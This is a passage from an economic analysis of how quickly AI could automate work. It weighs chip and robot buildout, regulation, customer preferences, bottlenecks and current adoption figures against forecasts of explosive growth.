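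Work like this still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes, so a model that scores 65% automates much less than 65% of the job. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer and older models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard.

A quality threshold of this kind tends to delay automation and then speed it up, because scores can rise for years before any task passes, and many tasks can then pass within a short time. Epoch AI has removed one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. The speed-up would be smaller if the last few standards, such as judging which findings matter, turned out to be much harder to meet than the rest.

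Reorganisation probably both delays the start of automation and lengthens its rollout. It delays the start because each firm must first learn to manage AI, which it mainly has to do once. It lengthens the rollout because a software company may change its methods in months, while a hospital or a government department takes a decade.

### Building data centres and robots

The machines that do office work are mostly computer chips. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, has grown faster because newer chips are especially good at running them. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold while raw computing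 power grew 2.6-fold. At these rates, a hundredfold increase takes three to five years.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used forecasts of memory-chip shipments to estimate how many AI agents two years of chip production could run. With today's best models, the agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figure is about 8 billion. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. However, these estimates count running time, and the hours an agent spends on tasks it can't do add nothing to output.

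Chip shortages could delay the automation of office work by a few years but are unlikely to stretch it over decades. Emberson and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Companies could also have to wait for data centres to be built before they can use the chips they buy.

Companies could also build more computing power than customers will pay for. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the new computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Investors are therefore betting that adoption will speed up from an already very fast pace. If the customers don't appear, investors may cut back, and a shortage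 of machines, as well as firms' reluctance to automate, would then delay the automation of later tasks.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that a delay of a few years between paying for machines and using them would reduce growth only slightly. A simple version of their digital-workers model gives a larger effect. If machines take an average of two years to start work, an economy that would have grown by 30% a year grows by about 21%. To get back to 30% growth, people would have to invest about 30% of output instead of 20%. Some countries have invested that much, so the delay would slow growth but wouldn't by itself rule out a rate of 30%.

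Physical work needs robots, which are harder to multiply. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of around $100,000 for an industrial welding robot in 2015. At that price, a billion robots would cost about as much as the world produces in a year, although prices should fall as factories gain experience. If factories started with an output of half a million general-purpose robots a year and doubled it every two years, they would take about 19 years to build a billion. With output doubling every three years, they would take about 27.

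Robot-building on this pattern would lengthen the rollout but concentrate it near the end. In the 19-year case, about half of the robots would arrive in the last two years. Since the last tasks to be automated are worth the most, a rollout limited by exponentially growing factory capacity could produce higher peak growth than an even-paced one of the same length.

### Regulation and liability

Governments could limit how companies train AI or where people may use it. Erdil and Besiroglu think limits on training could work for some time, because training runs above about 10^27 operations need very large data centres. AI chips are also concentrated in a few places. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. An agreement between those two governments would therefore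 cover most of this computing power.

A limit on AI training would become harder to enforce over time because training keeps getting cheaper. Besiroglu estimates that the cost of training a given model falls by about 60% a year. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $100,000 in ten years, which thousands of organisations could afford. Erdil and Besiroglu add that human brains learn with little energy and data, so costs could eventually fall much further. Enforcing a limit would then require surveillance on a scale that no government has attempted.

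AI would also keep improving if governments limited the size of the largest training run. If algorithms kept doubling in efficiency every 9 to 16 months, developers would gain four orders of magnitude of effective compute in 10 to 18 years, compared with about four years at the recent pace without the limit. A limit that began before the rollout would mostly delay its start. If governments later lifted the limit, companies could use the chips and algorithms they had accumulated, and the rollout could be shorter than it would have been without the limit.

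Erdil and Besiroglu cite England's attempt to keep the machines of the Industrial Revolution to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, the law banned skilled workers from emigrating and merchants from exporting machinery. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans as futile. Erdil and Besiroglu expect controls on AI to be more like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, than like the regulation of nuclear power. They think the economic and military rewards of AI would be too great for most governments to refuse.

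This argument is stronger against limits on training than against limits on use. England was trying to withhold machines from foreigners who wanted them. A rule that a doctor must sign every prescription applies to hospitals that the government already inspects, and cheaper training doesn't make it harder to enforce. Clancy lists many such rules, including clinical trials for new drugs, planning permission for buildings, and licences for lawyers, accountants and plumbers. He expects politicians to update them eventually, but slowly. Besiroglu accepts that regulation has arguably held back nuclear energy and human genetic modification, though he thinks the rewards from AI are much larger.

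Rules restricting the use of automation mainly lengthen its rollout, because legislatures and professional bodies change them one at a time. A general reform that lifted many of them at once would shorten it. While each rule is in force, it also leaves some tasks to people. In the earlier toy model with σ = 1/2, leaving 5% of tasks to people is enough to prevent a 50-year rollout from producing explosive growth.

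Differences between countries make a worldwide block on automation less likely. Suppose that countries with a fifth of world output allow full automation and grow by 35% a year, while the rest keep strict rules and grow by 3%. World growth is about 9% in the first year and reaches 30% after about 11 years, when the permissive countries produce more than four-fifths of world output. If a fairly small group of countries can sustain such growth alone, strict rules elsewhere only delay explosive growth worldwide. The permissive countries would still need enough chips, land and energy.

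Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation could delay AI's economic effects but is unlikely to hold growth near its historical rate for several decades. They don't rule out such a long slowdown, particularly if visible failures of AI systems frighten people into action.

Such failures could also slow adoption without any new law. If models still invent facts, a firm liable for the errors has reason to keep a person checking. Companies might even limit AI systems' independence on purpose, so that people stay in charge of important decisions. Erdil and Besiroglu regard this as different from regulation because each firm holds back in its own interest, without any need for coordination. The delay would last until AI became reliable enough. That could happen for many tasks at once if a single technical advance fixed the problem, or gradually if each use needed its own safeguards.

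### Customers who want a person

Some customers will prefer a human even when a machine does the job equally well. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* gives the example of coffee shops, where people pay for a barista although machines already make excellent coffee. It also argues that young children need affection to develop healthily, so parents would have good reason to refuse even a competent robot carer. Clancy adds the examples of live concerts and classroom teaching, which both continue despite cheap recordings.

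A preference like this has no set end date. If it is permanent, it lowers the share of tasks that machines ever take over, rather than delaying or stretching the rollout. If it fades as people who grew up with AI replace those who didn't, it stretches the rollout over a generation or more, roughly 25 to 30 years. It would affect the tasks that are already likely to be automated last, and delaying those tasks reduces peak growth the most.

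Erdil and Besiroglu think it very unlikely that a preference for human work will be enough to block explosive growth. They point to the large gains available from automating the other 90% to 95% of tasks, and suggest that AI systems might one day own property and buy things themselves, without caring whether a person made them. They also note that chip production, energy use or military strength could grow explosively even if consumers' spending on human services held measured output back. This last point is right, but it concerns growth in those quantities rather than in measured output.

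### When the obstacles pile up

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI together, with a different mix in each part of the economy. He doesn't claim that any one of these obstacles would be enough alone. Crops take a season to grow, and diseases take years to progress during a drug trial. A robot learning an undocumented trade may have to learn at an apprentice's pace, because the work generates data no faster. Some uses of AI might also cancel out, as when rival advertisers or both sides in a patent dispute use it. That would reduce the total gain from automation without affecting its timing.

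Besiroglu replies that people could avoid much of the waiting. Engineers who now launch one rocket, study the failure and try again next year could launch a hundred designs at once. AI could also design more informative experiments and replace some of them with simulations. Clancy finds these possibilities speculative. Running trials in parallel also doesn't shorten each one, so measuring a drug's effect after five years still takes five years.

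Whether many obstacles delay a rollout or stretch it depends on whether people can tackle them at the same time. Suppose that AI can already do every task, and that each obstacle lasts ten years on average, with the same chance of ending in any year. A task comes into use once all its obstacles have gone:

| Obstacles for each task | Time until 10% of tasks are in use | Further time until 90% are in use |
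|---|---|---|
| One | 1 year | 22 years |
| Five, tackled together | 10 years | 29 years |
| Ten, tackled together | 16 years | 30 years |
| Five, one after another | 24 years | 56 years |

When people tackle the obstacles at the same time, adding more of them mostly delays the start. Going from one obstacle to ten delays the start by 15 years but lengthens the main part of the rollout by only eight. Obstacles that appear one after another lengthen the main part much more. Clancy thinks both patterns are plausible, and says that solving old problems usually creates new ones. The rollout would also take longer if some fields had more obstacles than others, such as one in software and ten in medicine.

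### How much work AI is doing now

The Remote Labor Index, the clearest recent measure of finished work, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to this standard when the index came out. Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

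That rise covers about 14% of the projects that AI couldn't previously do. If machines took over that share of the economy's remaining tasks every year, output would grow by roughly 23% a year at σ = 0.3 and 34% at σ = 1/2. But the index measures AI's ability to do computer-based freelance projects, not how many clients have stopped hiring freelancers.

AI use is also rising quickly, at least among people who work with computers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily AI use has more than doubled. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, though only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. In biology, 17% of preprints acknowledge using language models. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month.

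None of these figures is an automation rate, because a mathematician who uses AI every day may delegate a tenth of the work or most of it. Acknowledgements also depend on what authors think they should disclose. Mathematicians and programmers can adopt a new tool without asking a regulator or rebuilding a factory, so they are probably among the fastest users.

Growth in world output has barely responded to AI and is still close to 3% a year. Clancy made a similar point in 2023, noting that the huge rise in computing power used to train AI over the previous decade had not accelerated growth. Besiroglu had put that rise at 100-million-fold, but the rate he gave, a doubling every six months, produces only about a millionfold rise in ten years. Either way, AI could not have raised growth much while few firms were using it for important work.

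Poor measurement could hide some of automation's effect on growth, but probably not much. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged 2.5%. They also cite studies finding that later revisions to US output figures don't consistently raise or lower the first estimates. New products can take years to enter the statistics, but a tenfold acceleration in growth would be hard to miss.

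Hong and colleagues suggest a simpler reason for the lag, which is that work meeting 65% of the required standards still fails. If that is the main cause, a few more years of progress could change the growth figures quickly, but better models alone will have less effect if the cause is slow reorganisation.

### The rollout time that each forecast implies

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) expects the fastest progress. It predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow it down, and gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, also expects AI's abilities to improve quickly and takes seriously the idea that AI will automate AI research.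 But it argues that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on what AI can do.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about when AI can do the work and the other about when people will use it. Besiroglu and Clancy disagree more directly about the chance of explosive growth, which they define as at least ten times the past century's growth rate for at least a decade. They take that to mean about 20% a year. Once AI can do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu puts the chance at 65% and Clancy puts it at 10% to 20%. Clancy points out that a decade of 20% growth would equal roughly 90 years of ordinary progress.

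Besiroglu argues that even if people keep a quarter of tasks, automation could raise output by a factor of ten to a hundred. On this view, growth would probably be explosive even if the rollout took decades, so Clancy's case requires it to take about a century. This overstates how slow the rollout could be and still produce explosive growth. A tenfold gain averages at least 20% a year only if it takes less than 13 years, and a hundredfold gain only if it takes about 25 or less. If the threshold for explosive growth is 30%, the limits are 9 and 18 years. A rollout of 40 or 50 years could therefore be slow enough for Clancy to be right, unless machines eventually take over nearly all of the last quarter too.

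| Position | Implied rollout time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A few years for cognitive abilities, with the time to use them left open | Inferred |
| Besiroglu | A few decades at most between enough computing power for 20% of tasks and for 90% | Stated |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 30 to 40 years at the slowest | Stated |
| Conversable Economist | More than 20 years | Inferred from modest growth effects for "a decade or two" |
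| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | Several decades | Inferred from how long firms took to adopt electricity and computers |
| Clancy | A century or more | Inferred from automation continuing at close to its past pace |

Around 2024, Erdil told Understanding AI that AI able to do all remote jobs was about 40 years away. This was a forecast of when AI would gain that ability, and the rollout afterwards could still be short. The forecast also looks slow compared with recent progress.

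In their debate, Clancy and Besiroglu cite a survey of economic experts in which 61% were uncertain whether AI developed over the following ten years would affect growth more than the internet had, and 20% thought it would. The survey predates every model described above, so it is weak evidence about what economists expect now.

If the AI Futures Project is right about capability, the rollout time depends almost entirely on adoption and on building machines. Suppose AI could do every task in 2028, with enough robots for the physical work, but each task still faced a single obstacle to automation, with the same chance of ending in any year. Automation would then follow a fixed-share path, with the same share of the remaining tasks automated each year. For growth to reach 30% a year, the obstacles could last no more than 7.6 years on average at σ = 1/2, or 5.4 years at σ = 0.3. If they lasted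 ten years on average, growth would be 22% at σ = 1/2 and 15% at σ = 0.3. If they lasted fifty years, about as long as electrification took, growth would be 4% and 3%, respectively.
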